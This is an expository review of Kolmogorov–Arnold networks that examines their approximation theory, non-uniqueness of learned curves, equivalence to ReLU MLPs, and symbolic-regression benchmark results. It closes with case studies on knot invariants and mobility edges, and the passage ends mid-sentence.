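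The exponent does not depend on the number of inputs. Fitting piecewise cubic polynomials directly to a general smooth function of d inputs gives an error that falls as the number of parameters to the power −4/d. One of Liu and colleagues' test functions, exp((1/100) Σ sin²(πx_i/2)), has 100 inputs and fits a [100,1,1] KAN exactly. Halving the error would take about 19% more parameters at the KAN rate, and about 34 million times as many at the general rate. In practice the gain can be smaller. Liu and colleagues found that the error of a [2,1,1] KAN on their worked example fell roughly as G^(−3), because a few points had much larger errors than the rest. The median error fell at a rate closer to G^(−4).

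All of this assumes that a smooth representation exists. Vitushkin's result means that some functions have none at any depth. Liu and colleagues argue that most functions in science and daily life are smooth and have a sparse structure, and they compare their attitude to that of physicists, who care more about typical cases than worst cases. This expectation is reasonable, but they do not prove it.

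Smoothness in the theorem's sense is also a much weaker condition than simplicity. The curve sin(50x) has derivatives of every order, but its fourth derivative is up to 6.25 million times as large as that of sin x, so a cubic spline needs a grid about 50 times finer to fit it equally well. The constant C includes such differences, since it depends on f and on the chosen representation. It therefore also depends on the number of inputs, a dependence that Liu and colleagues left to future work.

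The theorem also involves no data and no training. Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, added noisy data. They studied KANs with one hidden layer and a fixed number of hidden nodes, and assumed that the true function has this form, with curves that have r derivatives. They proved that the expected squared error of the best-fitting spline network falls with the number of data points N_p at least as fast as

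(log N_p / N_p)^(2r/(2r+1)).

Again, the exponent does not depend on the number of inputs d. For smooth functions in general, no method can guarantee a better rate than N_p^(−2r/(2r+d)). With r = 2 and 20 inputs, the exponent is −0.8 for the KAN and about −0.17 for the general rate. Liu, Chatzi and Lai attribute the difference to the structure they assumed in f, not to the architecture alone. In their simulations with 20 inputs, the KAN's error kept falling quickly as data accumulated, while the error of a nearest-neighbour method barely fell. But they had given the KAN the same graph as the target function, which someone searching for an unknown formula would not have. The proof also assumes that an algorithm finds the best fit.

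### One function, many graphs

A function that has one small representation usually has others, some of which differ only trivially. If a node adds g(x) and h(y), adding 5 to g and subtracting 5 from h leaves the sum unchanged. Wang, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On the expressiveness and spectral bias of KANs*, note that a single KAN layer with d inputs can therefore store a constant on any of d edges. Scale can also move between layers, as when a network lowers its L1 penalty without changing any prediction. These changes alter the plots and the edge norms, but they cancel when the software combines the pieces into a formula.

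Other changes alter the functions a reader sees. If a hidden node has only one active incoming edge, many pairs of functions on that edge and the next give the same result. For positive x, the network can compute x⁶ by squaring and then cubing, or by cubing and then squaring. If two hidden nodes both have straight lines as outgoing curves, any part of an incoming curve can move from one node to the other. One network might put sin x + x on a single edge, and another might split it into a sine and a straight line on separate edges.

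Multiplication gives a more serious example, because the alternatives have different graphs.

| Way of computing xy | Shape | Edges | Curves | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(log x + log y) | [2,1,1] | 3 | two logarithms and an exponential | positive only |
| ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 | [2,2,1] | 6 | four straight lines and two parabolas | any |
| ((x + y)² − (x² + y²))/2 | [2,2,1] | 6 | three straight lines and three parabolas | any |

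If all the training inputs are positive, the three versions make identical predictions, so more data from that range cannot favor one of them. But a reader would interpret them differently, because the first looks like a relation between logarithms and the other two look like differences of squares. The first also fails when an input is zero or negative. For division, Liu and colleagues used only positive numbers, and their pruned network had the logarithmic form x/y = exp(log x − log y).

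Even the second row of the table stands for infinitely many networks, because

xy = ((sx + y/s)² − (sx − y/s)²)/4

for any nonzero number s. With s = 2, the hidden nodes hold 2x + y/2 and 2x − y/2. Rescaling a whole node cannot produce this change, since x and y change by different factors.

A smaller graph can also be harder to recognise. In relativity, two velocities u and v along the same line, measured as fractions of the speed of light, combine to (u + v)/(1 + uv). Liu and colleagues built a KAN for this formula by hand and needed five layers, mostly for the multiplication and division. Their automatically pruned network had only two. They explain this with a trick known to physicists, which is to convert each velocity to a quantity called rapidity. Rapidities simply add, so

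(u + v)/(1 + uv) = tanh(artanh u + artanh v).

(The paper prints arctan for artanh, the inverse of tanh.) This identity needs only one hidden node, but the pruned network had two, so the explanation accounts for the network's depth but not its exact shape. A physicist might be delighted to find rapidity in a network, but someone who had never heard of it would see steep curves and might prefer the longer formula. Liu and colleagues remark that such compact networks can make interpretation "subtle".

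### When the curves are determined

Liu, Chatzi and Lai proved a uniqueness result for networks with a single hidden node that adds. At least two inputs must affect the node, and its outgoing curve must be continuous and either always rise or always fall. Any two such networks that compute the same function have the same curves up to stretching and shifting. Centring each curve on zero and fixing the overall scale leaves only a choice of sign.

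The worked example exp(sin(πx) + y²) meets these conditions. Any other [2,1,1] network of this kind that computes the same function must use a·sin(πx) + b₁ and a·y² + b₂ on its first two edges and an exponential on the last. The constants in symbolic fitting account for this scaling and shifting, so the three functions have the same names in every such network. The example was therefore unusually favorable, because its curves are familiar and, up to scaling and shifting, the only ones possible on that graph.

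The result compares one-node networks only with each other, so it does not rule out a larger network with different curves, such as the two-node versions of xy. Liu, Chatzi and Lai left the case of two or more hidden nodes open, and the family of formulas with s shows that that case would need an extra condition.

They also showed that accurate predictions do not imply stable curves. Negating every curve into a node and reflecting each outgoing curve about the vertical axis leaves the network's output unchanged. As the data grow, the best fit could keep switching between the two versions, so its predictions would converge to f but its curves would not converge. A change of sign is harmless to someone who wants a formula, but the same reasoning applies whenever several networks fit equally well, including networks that lead to different-looking formulas.

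Related work studies how much disturbance Kolmogorov's construction can withstand. *Kolmogorov–Arnold stability* (2025) considers an adversary who continuously distorts the values in the hidden layer, after which one may adjust only the outer function. A follow-up, *Kolmogorov–Arnold against bounded translations* (2026), constructs inner functions that tolerate any shift of the hidden values up to a limit known in advance. This helps with representing f but helps less with interpreting the network, because the shape of the outer function then depends on the disturbance as well as on f.

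### Rewriting KANs as multilayer perceptrons

KANs and MLPs can also be converted into each other. The simplest case is a KAN whose edge functions consist of straight segments, and an MLP whose fixed function is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which is zero for negative x and equal to x otherwise. A curve that rises with slope 1 until x = 0.5 and then falls with slope −1 is

φ(x) = x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5).

Each bend in a piecewise linear curve takes one ReLU node. *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks* (Schoots, Villani and uit de Bos, 2025) uses this idea to convert whole piecewise linear KANs exactly into ReLU MLPs. By the paper's count, the resulting MLP has no more nonzero parameters than the KAN, but it is very wide and most of its possible connections are missing.

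Wang and colleagues covered smoother splines, with max(0, x)^k as the MLP's fixed function. Their results are lopsided:

- An MLP of width W and depth L becomes a KAN of the same width, at most twice the depth, and a grid of only two intervals.
- A KAN of width W, depth L and grid size G becomes an MLP of width (G + 2k + 1)W² and at most twice the depth. This works only if the edge functions have no SiLU term, which such an MLP cannot reproduce exactly.

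For a KAN with five nodes per layer, G = 5 and k = 3, the MLP would have 300 nodes per layer. Between two hidden layers, the KAN has 25 edges with 200 spline weights in total, while a fully connected MLP of that width has 90,000 weights. Schoots and colleagues' conversion appears to need far fewer weights than Wang and colleagues', largely because Schoots and colleagues count only the nonzero weights, while Wang and colleagues count all the weights an MLP of that size would have. Wang and colleagues do not know whether a smaller MLP would suffice for deep networks.

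Schoots and colleagues suggest that people could train a ReLU network and then translate it into a KAN to benefit from the KAN's "enhanced interpretability". Their construction gives little reason to expect this benefit. In the translated KAN, every edge from an input is a straight line, and every later edge is a ReLU multiplied by a number, possibly with a constant added. The plots would show the MLP's weights as slopes, so a network with thousands of weights would still be hard to interpret as thousands of plotted lines.

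The conversions therefore count against the claim that KANs are inherently interpretable, because every ReLU network, however opaque, can be rewritten exactly as a KAN. The worked example is readable because it has three edges with familiar curves on them. Keeping each curve on a single edge may still make training more likely to produce a readable network, but only experiments can test that.

Theory offers some hints about training. MLPs tend to learn slow variations in the data first and fast ones much later, a tendency called spectral bias. Wang and colleagues proved that a single-layer KAN with a fine grid has much less of it. When they trained both kinds of network on a sum of ten sine waves of different frequencies, sufficiently large KANs learned nearly all the waves at about the same time, within 8,000 steps, while even large MLPs still fit the fastest ones poorly after 80,000. But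 noise also varies quickly. Wang and colleagues found KANs more prone to overfitting, and a spline that has fit the noise is harder to match with a named function.

### From existence to discovery

Poggio, one of the critics of 1989, has since given a general reason to expect sparse structure. *A Perspective* (Poggio, 2026) argues that every function a computer can evaluate efficiently is a composition of simpler functions, each with only a few inputs. This covers far more than the smooth formulas that Liu and colleagues had in mind. But the number of simpler functions only has to stay within a polynomial limit, so a graph with a million nodes may qualify. Poggio adds that gradient descent often needs a large, dense network to find the sparse structure.

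KAN users rely on penalties and pruning to reduce a large network to a small one, and none of the theorems above covers those steps. If the graph is still large after pruning, a small one may not exist, or training may have failed to find it.

A small final graph does not prove that its formula is the law behind the data. Suppose velocity addition is measured only for objects slower than 300 kilometres per second, a thousandth of the speed of light. The relativistic formula then differs from u + v by at most about one part in a million. With ordinary measurement errors the two fit equally well, and u + v needs only two edges, each with a linear function. A method that selects for fewer edges and simpler functions would return u + v, which is wrong at high speeds.

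## Tests in which the true formula is known

Researchers can test whether pruning leads to the right formula by starting with a formula they choose. They compute its value at about a thousand random inputs, train a KAN on only that data, prune it, assign a symbolic function to each remaining curve, and compare the result with the original formula.

Some studies report only the network's error on fresh inputs. Others check whether the pruned graph is correct, meaning that its edges can represent the true formula. The strictest check is for exact recovery, where the extracted formula is equivalent to the original. A low error guarantees neither a correct graph nor exact recovery. Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*, tested eight symbolic regression programs on physics formulas with irrelevant inputs added.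 One program, DSR, predicted almost perfectly (R² above 0.999) on 23 of the 30 easiest problems but found the true formula for only three.

Tests of exact recovery also need a rule for what counts as the same formula. Sovrano and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* that two functions can be indistinguishable over a limited range, and that one formula can be written in many ways. SRBench, a standard set of symbolic regression problems, accepts a formula that differs from the true one only by an added constant or a constant factor. *Closed-form Solutions* (2024) uses a stricter rule, requiring an equivalent form after simplification and a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸.

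Many tests of KANs measure only prediction error. *Geometry-Constrained Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026), for example, compares 15 models on 50 equations this way, so a good score shows that a model fits closely but not that it found the correct formula.

### The toy tasks of 2024

Liu and colleagues tried their procedure on six small tasks. For three of them they give the shape before and after pruning:

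| Function | Before | After | Curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy | [2,5,1] | [2,2,1] | straight lines and parabolas |
| x/y, for positive inputs | [2,5,1] | [2,1,1] | logarithms and an exponential |
| √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²) | [4,3,3,1] | [4,2,1,1] | straight lines, parabolas and a square root |

The last function is the distance between two points in a plane. The network's first layer has to subtract the coordinates, its second to square the differences, and its third to take the square root of their sum. Pruning cut the network from 24 edges to 11, of which the formula needs seven. However, Liu and colleagues started with three layers of edges, the number the formula requires, whereas a user who didn't know the formula would have had to guess the depth.

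Another task was exp(J₀(20x) + y²), where J₀ is a Bessel function and J₀(20x) crosses zero twelve times between x = −1 and x = 1. The spline learned this curve numerically. The function library had no Bessel function, so the network could not recover the exact formula, but the plot still showed a wave in x and a parabola in y being added and then exponentiated.

The network also learned recognisable curves on the two remaining tasks. For tanh(5(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + x₃⁴ − 1)), which imitates a sudden physical transition, it learned fourth powers and a tanh. For the first decimal digit of a number between 0 and 1, it learned a spike at the position of each digit.

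These tests assess the graph and the curves, which Liu and colleagues judged from plots. The researchers show one network for each task, so the results establish that the procedure can work on these functions but not how often it does.

### Functions with no known small graph

In all of those tasks except the digits, the researchers could work out a suitable graph in advance. For a second set of tests, Liu and colleagues chose 15 special functions of two variables, such as elliptic integrals and Bessel functions whose order is an input. They trained KANs five nodes wide and two to six layers deep, refined the grid from 3 intervals to 200, used three seeds for each setting, and pruned some of the networks. For every function, their best KAN had a lower test error than their best MLP. The margin ranged from 13% for one Bessel function to a factor of about 330 for a Legendre function.

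The pruned graphs were surprisingly small, but their size depended on how much error the researchers would accept. For each function, they listed the smallest shape with an RMSE below 0.01. For the modified Bessel function of the second kind, that was [2,1,1], with three edges and an RMSE of 0.0049. A [2,2,1] network, which has one more hidden node, had an RMSE of 0.000025, nearly 200 times lower. The [2,1,1] graph was therefore an approximation, and a stricter cutoff would have ruled it out.

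Five of the 15 functions are spherical harmonics, which describe patterns on a sphere. These were relatively easy to fit because the real part of each is a curve in one angle multiplied by a curve in the other, which a [2,2,1] KAN can represent exactly. Two of the five depend on only one angle, and they had the lowest errors in the whole set, about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

### The 27 Feynman equations

Liu and colleagues also used 27 equations from the Feynman dataset, each with at least two variables and rewritten without physical units. For each equation, they built a KAN shape by hand from the formula and compared it with the shape left after pruning. The unpruned KANs were again five nodes wide and two to six layers deep. The MLPs had the same width and range of depths, which makes them a narrow baseline, and each used one of three fixed nonlinear functions. The researchers ran every setting with three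 seeds and reported the lowest test error over all seeds and depths.

Liu and colleagues found that KANs and MLPs "behave comparably on average". In their table, the pruned KAN has a lower error than the MLP on 15 equations and a higher error on 12. The KAN's largest advantage is a factor of about 115 in error, on the formula for the brightness of two interfering waves, while the MLP's largest is a factor of about 14, on a formula for the density of polar molecules in an electric field. They suggest that most of these equations are too smooth and simple for splines to help much, unlike the oscillating special functions.

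The table also shows that a correct graph does not guarantee a good fit. The hand-built graphs can represent their formulas exactly, yet the pruned KANs had lower errors on 20 of the 27 equations. For Snell's law of refraction, arcsin(n sin θ), the RMSE was 0.12 with the hand-built graph and 0.0008 with the pruned one. Even with the right connections, training still has to find the right curves, and more layers can make that harder.

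All these errors come from networks that still had splines on their edges. The lowest is about 5 × 10⁻⁶, far above machine precision, so the 15-to-12 result compares prediction errors and not exact recovery.

Pruning usually produced smaller graphs than the researchers had built. For 1/(1 + ab), they had used the shape [2,2,1,1], and pruning found [2,1,1]. When a and b are positive, the smaller graph can compute the formula by adding log a to log b and applying 1/(1 + e^z) to the sum z. A reader who knows logarithms can follow that, but some of the other small graphs are much harder to explain.

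### Velocity addition as a test of readability

The researchers used the relativistic formula for adding two velocities, (u + v)/(1 + uv), as an example. Pruning replaced their five-layer design with a [2,2,1] network. They explained this network using rapidity, the artanh of a velocity. For two velocities of half the speed of light, adding the rapidities and converting back gives 0.8 times the speed of light, as does the original formula.

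This is less impressive as a discovery than it looks, because Liu and colleagues already knew about rapidity and recognised it "in hindsight". They suggest that somebody without the concept could have found it from the network, but they did not test this. They also do not report matching the learned curves to artanh.

The fit also doesn't show whether the network learned rapidity. The pruned network's RMSE was 0.0012, compared with 0.0011 for the hand-built KAN and 0.0006 for the MLP. The researchers drew u and v from the full range between −1 and 1, and artanh diverges at both ends. No spline can fit it all the way to those ends, so even a network that had learned rapidity would have shown errors near them. A user would have to decide whether the errors came from the spline or from a wrong hypothesis.

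Liu and colleagues concede the general problem, writing that information in very compact graphs is "squashed into a smaller space than what we are comfortable with". The sparsity penalties favor networks with few strong edges, whether or not the quantities at their nodes are familiar to people.

### From 255 parameters to nine

The toy tasks have since worked in other hands. Kucherenko and Shah (2026), in *Geometry-Aware R-Structured Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, wrote their own KAN software in MATLAB and repeated the test on f(x, y) = xy with 1,000 training points. They recorded the error at each stage:

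| Stage | Parameters | Test RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full network, [2,5,1] | 255 | 0.0072 |
| Pruned and retrained, [2,2,1] | 102 | 0.00052 |
| Named functions | 9 | about 10⁻¹⁷ |

Pruning and retraining reduced the error by a factor of 14. Replacing the learned curves with named functions then reduced it by about thirteen orders of magnitude, to the computer's rounding limit. An error this small is strong evidence that the formula was recovered exactly. Six curves with four constants each would give 24 constants, so the last step must also have fixed or merged most of them.

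Kucherenko and Shah also repeated the worked example exp(sin(πx) + y²). Their network shrank from 195 parameters to 51 and then to 12, and its test RMSE fell from 0.0042 to 0.0028 and then to zero. Both functions came from the original paper, so these results confirm that the procedure is reproducible but don't show whether it works on new formulas.

Gao, Yi and Sun (2026) object in *MorphingNet* that matching splines to named functions is only approximate, so the exported formula loses accuracy. Here the formula gained accuracy, because every function was identified correctly and the remaining constants could take their true values. If even one edge is assigned the wrong function, the formula can easily be less accurate than the splines it replaces.

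### Against symbolic regression programs

The best head-to-head results for a KAN-based method come from *KAN-SR* (Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez, 2025). It uses the problems of Matsubara and colleagues, who revised the Feynman dataset to give the variables realistic ranges, some spanning many orders of magnitude. The 120 equations are in three groups, and a second version of each adds irrelevant inputs. The table gives the share of formulas each method recovered under SRBench's rule.

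| Equations | PySR | KAN-SR | PySR, irrelevant inputs added | KAN-SR, irrelevant inputs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 easy | 60% | 93.3% | 20% | 86.7% |
| 40 medium | 30% | 60% | 5% | 55% |
| 50 hard | 4% | 12% | 0% | 10% |

KAN-SR recovered 58 of the 120 formulas. PySR, the strongest of the eight other programs on the original problems, recovered 32. With irrelevant inputs, KAN-SR recovered 53 and PySR recovered 8.

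But KAN-SR differs greatly from the procedure of training a KAN, pruning it and naming its curves. It first fits a list of simple products and quotients by brute force. It also uses tests from an earlier program, AI Feynman, to split a problem into parts with fewer variables, and it can take the logarithm of the output to make a formula simpler. The KANs then handle what is left. Each has a single layer of curves, which the network adds or multiplies, and the option of deeper networks was switched off in all the experiments. The recovery rates do not separate the KANs' contribution from that of the other steps.

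Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez also weakened the comparison by taking the rates for PySR and the other programs from the 2022 benchmark paper instead of running the programs again. They say they tuned their penalty for complicated functions "during experimentation", an advantage that a program with fixed settings doesn't have.

PySR's newer results are also mixed. *DeepPySR* (2026) reports that PySR exactly recovered the formula for a bell curve from 1,000 clean samples. On Newton's law of gravitation, written with the coordinates of both bodies, PySR stalled at an R² of 0.998 with an expression of 41 parts. Liu and colleagues' pruned KANs had their highest error among the 27 equations on the dimensionless form of the same law. Formulas that combine multiplication, division and three squared differences are evidently hard for both approaches.

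Plain KANs have a poorer record against other programs, as their second-to-last place on GEOBENCH suggested. *Closed-form Solutions* tested KANs on four differential equations with known solutions, and the KANs recovered none of the solutions in 20 runs on each equation. One solution, 2.5x₁⁴ − 1.3x₂³ + 0.5x₃², needs only three edges leading to one output. The KANs had to learn it from the differential equation and its boundary values instead of from samples of the solution, and their errors were still large at the end of training. They therefore failed before the step of matching curves to named functions. Two rival methods, one based on genetic programming, also recovered nothing, while the paper's own method succeeded every time.

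In *Discovering the Gell-Mann-Okubo Formula with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026), a KAN does better than PySR on a known law of particle physics. The Gell-Mann–Okubo formula gives the masses of a family of eight particles from two quantum numbers, I and Y:

M = a + bY + c(I(I + 1) − Y²/4).

The KAN's formula had an RMSE of 1.10 MeV, and PySR's had an RMSE of 3.18 MeV. When the researchers gave PySR additional features based on physics, its error fell to 0.75 MeV, lower than the KAN's.

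The KAN's advantage over the unaided PySR means less than the numbers suggest. The eight particles have only four different combinations of I and Y, and the KAN's formula has four constants:

M = 1115.50 − 188.26Y + 39.14 I(I + 1) − 17.03Y².

A formula of this form with four constants can match any four masses, whether or not it is a law. PySR's formula had three constants. The true law fixes the coefficient of Y² at −1/4 of that of I(I + 1), but in the KAN's formula the ratio is about −0.44. The KAN's formula has the right kinds of terms but not the right ratio between their coefficients, so this was not exact recovery.

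Newer methods have done better. MorphingNet is a network whose units are formulas with adjustable constants, so it needs no splines. Gao and colleagues tested it on 104 formulas built from functions in its library, and it recovered 96.

### Are KANs less brittle?

Liu and colleagues argue that symbolic regression is "brittle and hard to debug", and that a KAN is more robust because it searches continuously. KAN-SR's results give this some support. When irrelevant inputs were added, KAN-SR lost five of its 58 formulas, while PySR lost 24 of its 32. A KAN can gradually flatten the edges from an irrelevant input, whereas a program that searches over expressions has more variables to try at every position.

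However, the search stops being continuous when each curve has to be matched to a symbolic function. Sovrano and colleagues examined that step on ten Feynman equations, with a library of 25 functions and networks that included two multiplication nodes. They varied the width, the strength of the penalty and the number of pruning rounds. On the formula for friction, a product of two inputs, the standard method of matching each curve separately gave a median RMSE of about 3.1. Choosing each function by its effect on the whole network's error reduced the median to about 0.18.

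A product should be easy for a network with multiplication nodes, but even 0.18 is far from machine precision. Sovrano and colleagues had turned off the software's preference for simpler functions, and that preference might have helped the standard method. Still, the cause they describe is general: a poor choice between similar functions on one edge distorts the values that reach the next.

Others have had trouble at an earlier stage. *Symbolic Foundation Regressor on Complex Networks* (2025) reports that adjusting the structure and parameters of its KAN baseline for each equation "proved challenging". Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez found that large, deep KANs become diffuse and make formulas harder to extract. They add that, "unlike other methods", KAN-SR often returns no well-fitting equation if the true formula lies outside the limited set it can express. Liu and colleagues criticised symbolic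 regression for the same all-or-nothing behaviour.

The claim of robustness is much better supported for prediction. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Bagrow and Bongard, 2025) trained ordinary KANs on ten standard test formulas, using three architectures for each. The median error was below 1% of the output's spread in 29 of the 30 cases. A variant designed to make the edges more symbolic met that limit in only 23 cases, but it matched or beat the ordinary KAN in every comparison on a separate score for symbolic fidelity.

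### What clean data leave out

In most of these tests the data had no noise, so the user could stop searching when the error fell to 10⁻¹⁷. This stopping rule doesn't work with measured data, because noise keeps the error from falling that low.

The right answer can be hard to see even when it is close. Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez simulated a fermentation in which the biomass X grows on a nutrient S and slows its own growth as it accumulates. With 2% noise, KAN-SR returned the formula on the right for the growth rate on the left:

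30.87XS / ((X + 121.87)(S + 105.4))  →  0.25XS / (S + 103.51).

The recovered formula leaves out the effect of crowding, yet its predictions agreed closely with the test data. The simulations had only enough nutrient for X to reach about 7, so the missing factor changed the growth rate by about 5% at most. The formula would overestimate growth in a much denser culture. The researchers could see the omission only because they had written the true equation.

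Test designers also choose functions that a short formula can express, and they usually make sure that the program has the operators needed to write it. Gao and colleagues note that SRBench gives every method the operators that the benchmark's known formulas need. A scientist looking for an unknown law can't be sure of including the right operators.

Testing on smooth functions also favours KANs. When Kucherenko and Shah added a sudden jump inside a rectangle to sin(πx) + y², an ordinary [2,5,1] KAN had a test RMSE of 0.28, compared with 0.11 for an MLP. The formula with the jump is still short, but a KAN's smooth curves and additions are poorly suited to it.

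Finally, a synthetic dataset includes every variable in its formula, but Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez acknowledge that real data may lack a key variable. In that case, no formula in the measured inputs can be the true one. A KAN would still fit the data as well as it could, and pruning might still leave a small graph with familiar curves.

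## Case studies in mathematics and science

Researchers have also trained KANs on problems from knot theory, physics and materials science. In most of these studies they already knew the law, so the KAN could at best rediscover it. That knowledge could influence which inputs they supplied, which functions they allowed and when they stopped simplifying. A formula counts as a discovery only if it was unknown beforehand and is confirmed by evidence that was not used to find it, such as a proof, an experiment or new data.

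### Predicting the signature of a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, and two knots count as the same if one can be bent into the other without passing through itself. Mathematicians tell knots apart by invariants, quantities that bending does not change. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the signature σ, which is always an even number. Others describe the geometry of the space around the knot.

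A team at Google DeepMind had earlier trained an MLP to predict the signature from other invariants and measured which inputs mattered most. Mathematicians then noticed that the signature closely follows a quantity called the slope,

Re(λ/μ) = λμ_r / (μ_r² + μ_i²),

and proved a new theorem that limits the difference between 2σ and the slope. The real number λ and the complex number μ = μ_r + iμ_i are two geometric invariants, the longitudinal and the meridional translation. This was a genuine discovery, and it came from an ordinary MLP and human experts.

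Liu and colleagues trained a [17,1,14] KAN on the same problem, with 17 invariants as inputs and one output for each of 14 possible signatures. It has 31 edges and about 200 parameters, and it predicted the signature correctly for 81.6% of test knots. DeepMind's MLP scored 78.0% with about 300,000 parameters, although another group later reached 80% with an MLP that had only 60 parameters. Because the KAN has a single hidden node, all 14 outputs depend on one number, which is the sum of 17 curves, one for each invariant.

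The network plot showed a strong edge from μ_r, weaker ones from μ_i and λ, and little from the other inputs. A [3,1,14] KAN with only those three inputs reached 78.2% accuracy. DeepMind's analysis had ranked μ_i highest, so Liu and colleagues tested the two parts of μ separately. Accuracy was 65.0% with μ_r alone and 43.8% with μ_i alone. This result is useful for interpretability in the least demanding sense, which is seeing which inputs matter.

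To get a formula, they treated the signature as an ordinary number and trained smaller KANs on the three inputs:

| Formula | Source | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| λμ_r / (μ_r² + μ_i²) | mathematicians working with DeepMind | 83.1% |
| sum of three curves | [3,1] KAN | 62.6% |
| tangent of a sum of exponentials | [3,1,1] KAN | 71.9% |
| nested expression with over 20 fitted constants | [3,2,1] KAN | 84.0% |
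| 4.76λμ_r / (6.05μ_r² + 3.54μ_i² + 3.09μ_i) | [3,2,1] KAN, refitted as a ratio of polynomials | 82.8% |
| ratio of two quadratics in μ_r and λ | two [3,1] KANs, divided by hand | 77.8% |

The most accurate KAN formula scores 0.9 percentage points higher than the human formula, which has no fitted constants. But the KAN formula contains a sine, a tangent, an arctangent, a cube and several exponentials, which makes it hard to see that the slope is the important quantity.

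The formula that scored 82.8% looks much more like the slope, but only because Liu and colleagues assumed that the answer was one polynomial divided by another, which they already knew to be the slope's form. But the slope depends only on the ratio of λ to μ, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. The KAN's formula lacks this property because of its extra term 3.09μ_i, and a mathematician who started from that formula would still have to notice that the term does not belong.

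The last formula in the table is the most surprising, because the networks did not use μ_i although it was available. It shows that two of the three inputs carry most of the information, though its accuracy is about five percentage points lower than the slope's.

### Searching for other relations among knots

People had chosen the signature as the output, so Liu and colleagues tried a method that treats all 18 invariants alike and looks for any equation connecting them.

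They trained a [18,1,1] KAN to distinguish real knots from fake ones. To make the fakes, they shuffled each invariant separately across the dataset, which kept its overall distribution but destroyed its relation to the others. They fixed the last edge as a narrow bell curve centred on zero, so the network could output 1 for a real knot only if the 18 first-layer curves added up to nearly zero:

g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g₁₈(x₁₈) ≈ 0.

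A single network tends to find one relation and miss the rest, so they trained 200 networks, using 100 seeds at each of two penalty strengths. The results fell into three groups, and all three relations were already known:

- The signature depends on μ_r and λ, as in the earlier experiments.
- The logarithm of the cusp volume V, another geometric invariant, is the sum of the logarithms of μ_r and λ, so V = μ_r λ.
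- The length of a short closed path around the knot is closely related to the injectivity radius, which measures how tightly the surrounding space closes up on itself.

Liu and colleagues describe the second relation as true by definition. In the usual convention, with λ real, the cusp volume is half the product of λ and |μ_i|, where μ_i is the imaginary part of μ, so they may have named the wrong part of μ. The factor of one half would only shift one of the curves.

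They write that "we have not discovered anything new yet" and suggest that deeper networks might find more. An [18,1,1] network can express products through logarithms, but it cannot express a relation such as the slope formula exactly, because μ_r² and μ_i² must be added before the division. The search therefore covered only a narrow class of equations.

### Where electrons stop moving

In an orderly crystal, an electron's quantum state can spread through the whole material. Disorder can confine the state to a small region, an effect called Anderson localization, and the material then stops conducting. In some systems a boundary called the mobility edge separates the energies of localized states from those of extended ones.

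Liu and colleagues simulated three simple models in which an electron moves along a chain of sites. The energy of each site follows a wave whose wavelength is an irrational multiple of the site spacing, so the pattern never repeats. Physicists had already derived the mobility edges, which separate localized states from extended ones. The data were computed electron states, with a measure of how far each one spreads, and the KAN had to classify each state as localized or extended. The researchers present the work through Alice, the imaginary user from their worked example, now a new PhD student in physics.

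In the first model, Alice assumes that the boundary has the form λ = h(E), where λ is the strength of the wave and E is the electron's energy. She fixes every other function, which reduces the problem to fitting one curve. With this much already assumed, the KAN learns an h that matches the known curve well.

The second model has another parameter, α, which changes the shape of the wave. Alice trains a [4,2,1,1] KAN with a fixed S-shaped function on its last edge and reaches 98.7% accuracy. The network ignores the fourth input, the starting position φ of the wave, which is correct. Most of the curves look straight or parabolic, so she restricts the function library to these two types, and the software returns

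1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0.

The true boundary is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0. Multiplying an equation of this kind by a constant does not move the boundary, so one can divide the KAN's version by 21.06 and compare the coefficients:

| Term | KAN formula | True formula |
|---|---|---|
| αE | 1 | 1 |
| λ | 2.14 | 2 |
| constant | −2.59 | −2 |
| α² | 0.17 | 0 |
| E² | 0.07 | 0 |
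| α | 0.04 | 0 |
| E | 0.03 | 0 |

The coefficient of λ is 7% too large and the constant is 29% too large. The squared terms are probably left over from building αE out of squares of sums, which requires the unwanted squares to cancel.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Alice could get close to the truth by crossing out the small terms and rounding the remaining coefficients to small integers. However, ordinary rounding gives αE + 2λ − 3 = 0. The small terms partly compensate for the error in the constant, so she would have to refit the constant after removing them.

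The formula classifies about 99% of the states correctly (99.0% in the table of results, 98.9% in the text), but it locates the boundary less accurately. When α = 0, the true boundary is at λ = 1 for every energy. The KAN formula gives 1.21 for E = 0 and 1.04 for E = 2. A formula can misplace the boundary and still classify most states correctly if few of them lie near it, so a high classification score is weak evidence that the formula is right.

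### Simplifying a harder boundary by hand

In the third model, electrons can jump between distant sites, and a parameter p controls how quickly long jumps become less likely. The true boundary is

E + e^p − λ cosh p = 0,

which classifies 98.6% of the states correctly. A [4,2,1,1] KAN reaches only about 75%, so Alice switches to [4,3,1,1] and gets 98.4%. The automatic formula, with a large function library, scores 97.1%. It is a tangle of sines, arctangents, exponentials and hyperbolic tangents with no resemblance to the true one. She then simplifies the network by hand:

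| Step | Accuracy in the text | Accuracy in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Prune to [4,2,1,1] | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Make the functions that do not depend on p linear or quadratic | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Then either use cosh for the functions of p | 96.9% | 96.6% |
| Or use quadratics for the functions of p | 95.4% | 95.4% |

Pruning lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points compared with the [4,3,1,1] network, the next step does not lower it further, and each of the two final choices lowers it more than pruning does. The text and the table in Liu and colleagues' paper are inconsistent about the version with cosh. They are also inconsistent about the step before it, because the formula in the table still has a sine and an arctangent of λ, which are neither linear nor quadratic.

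The version with cosh shows how hard exact recovery can be even with a correct guess. Its formula combines two hidden nodes, one of which it squares. The true boundary can be written in the same layout:

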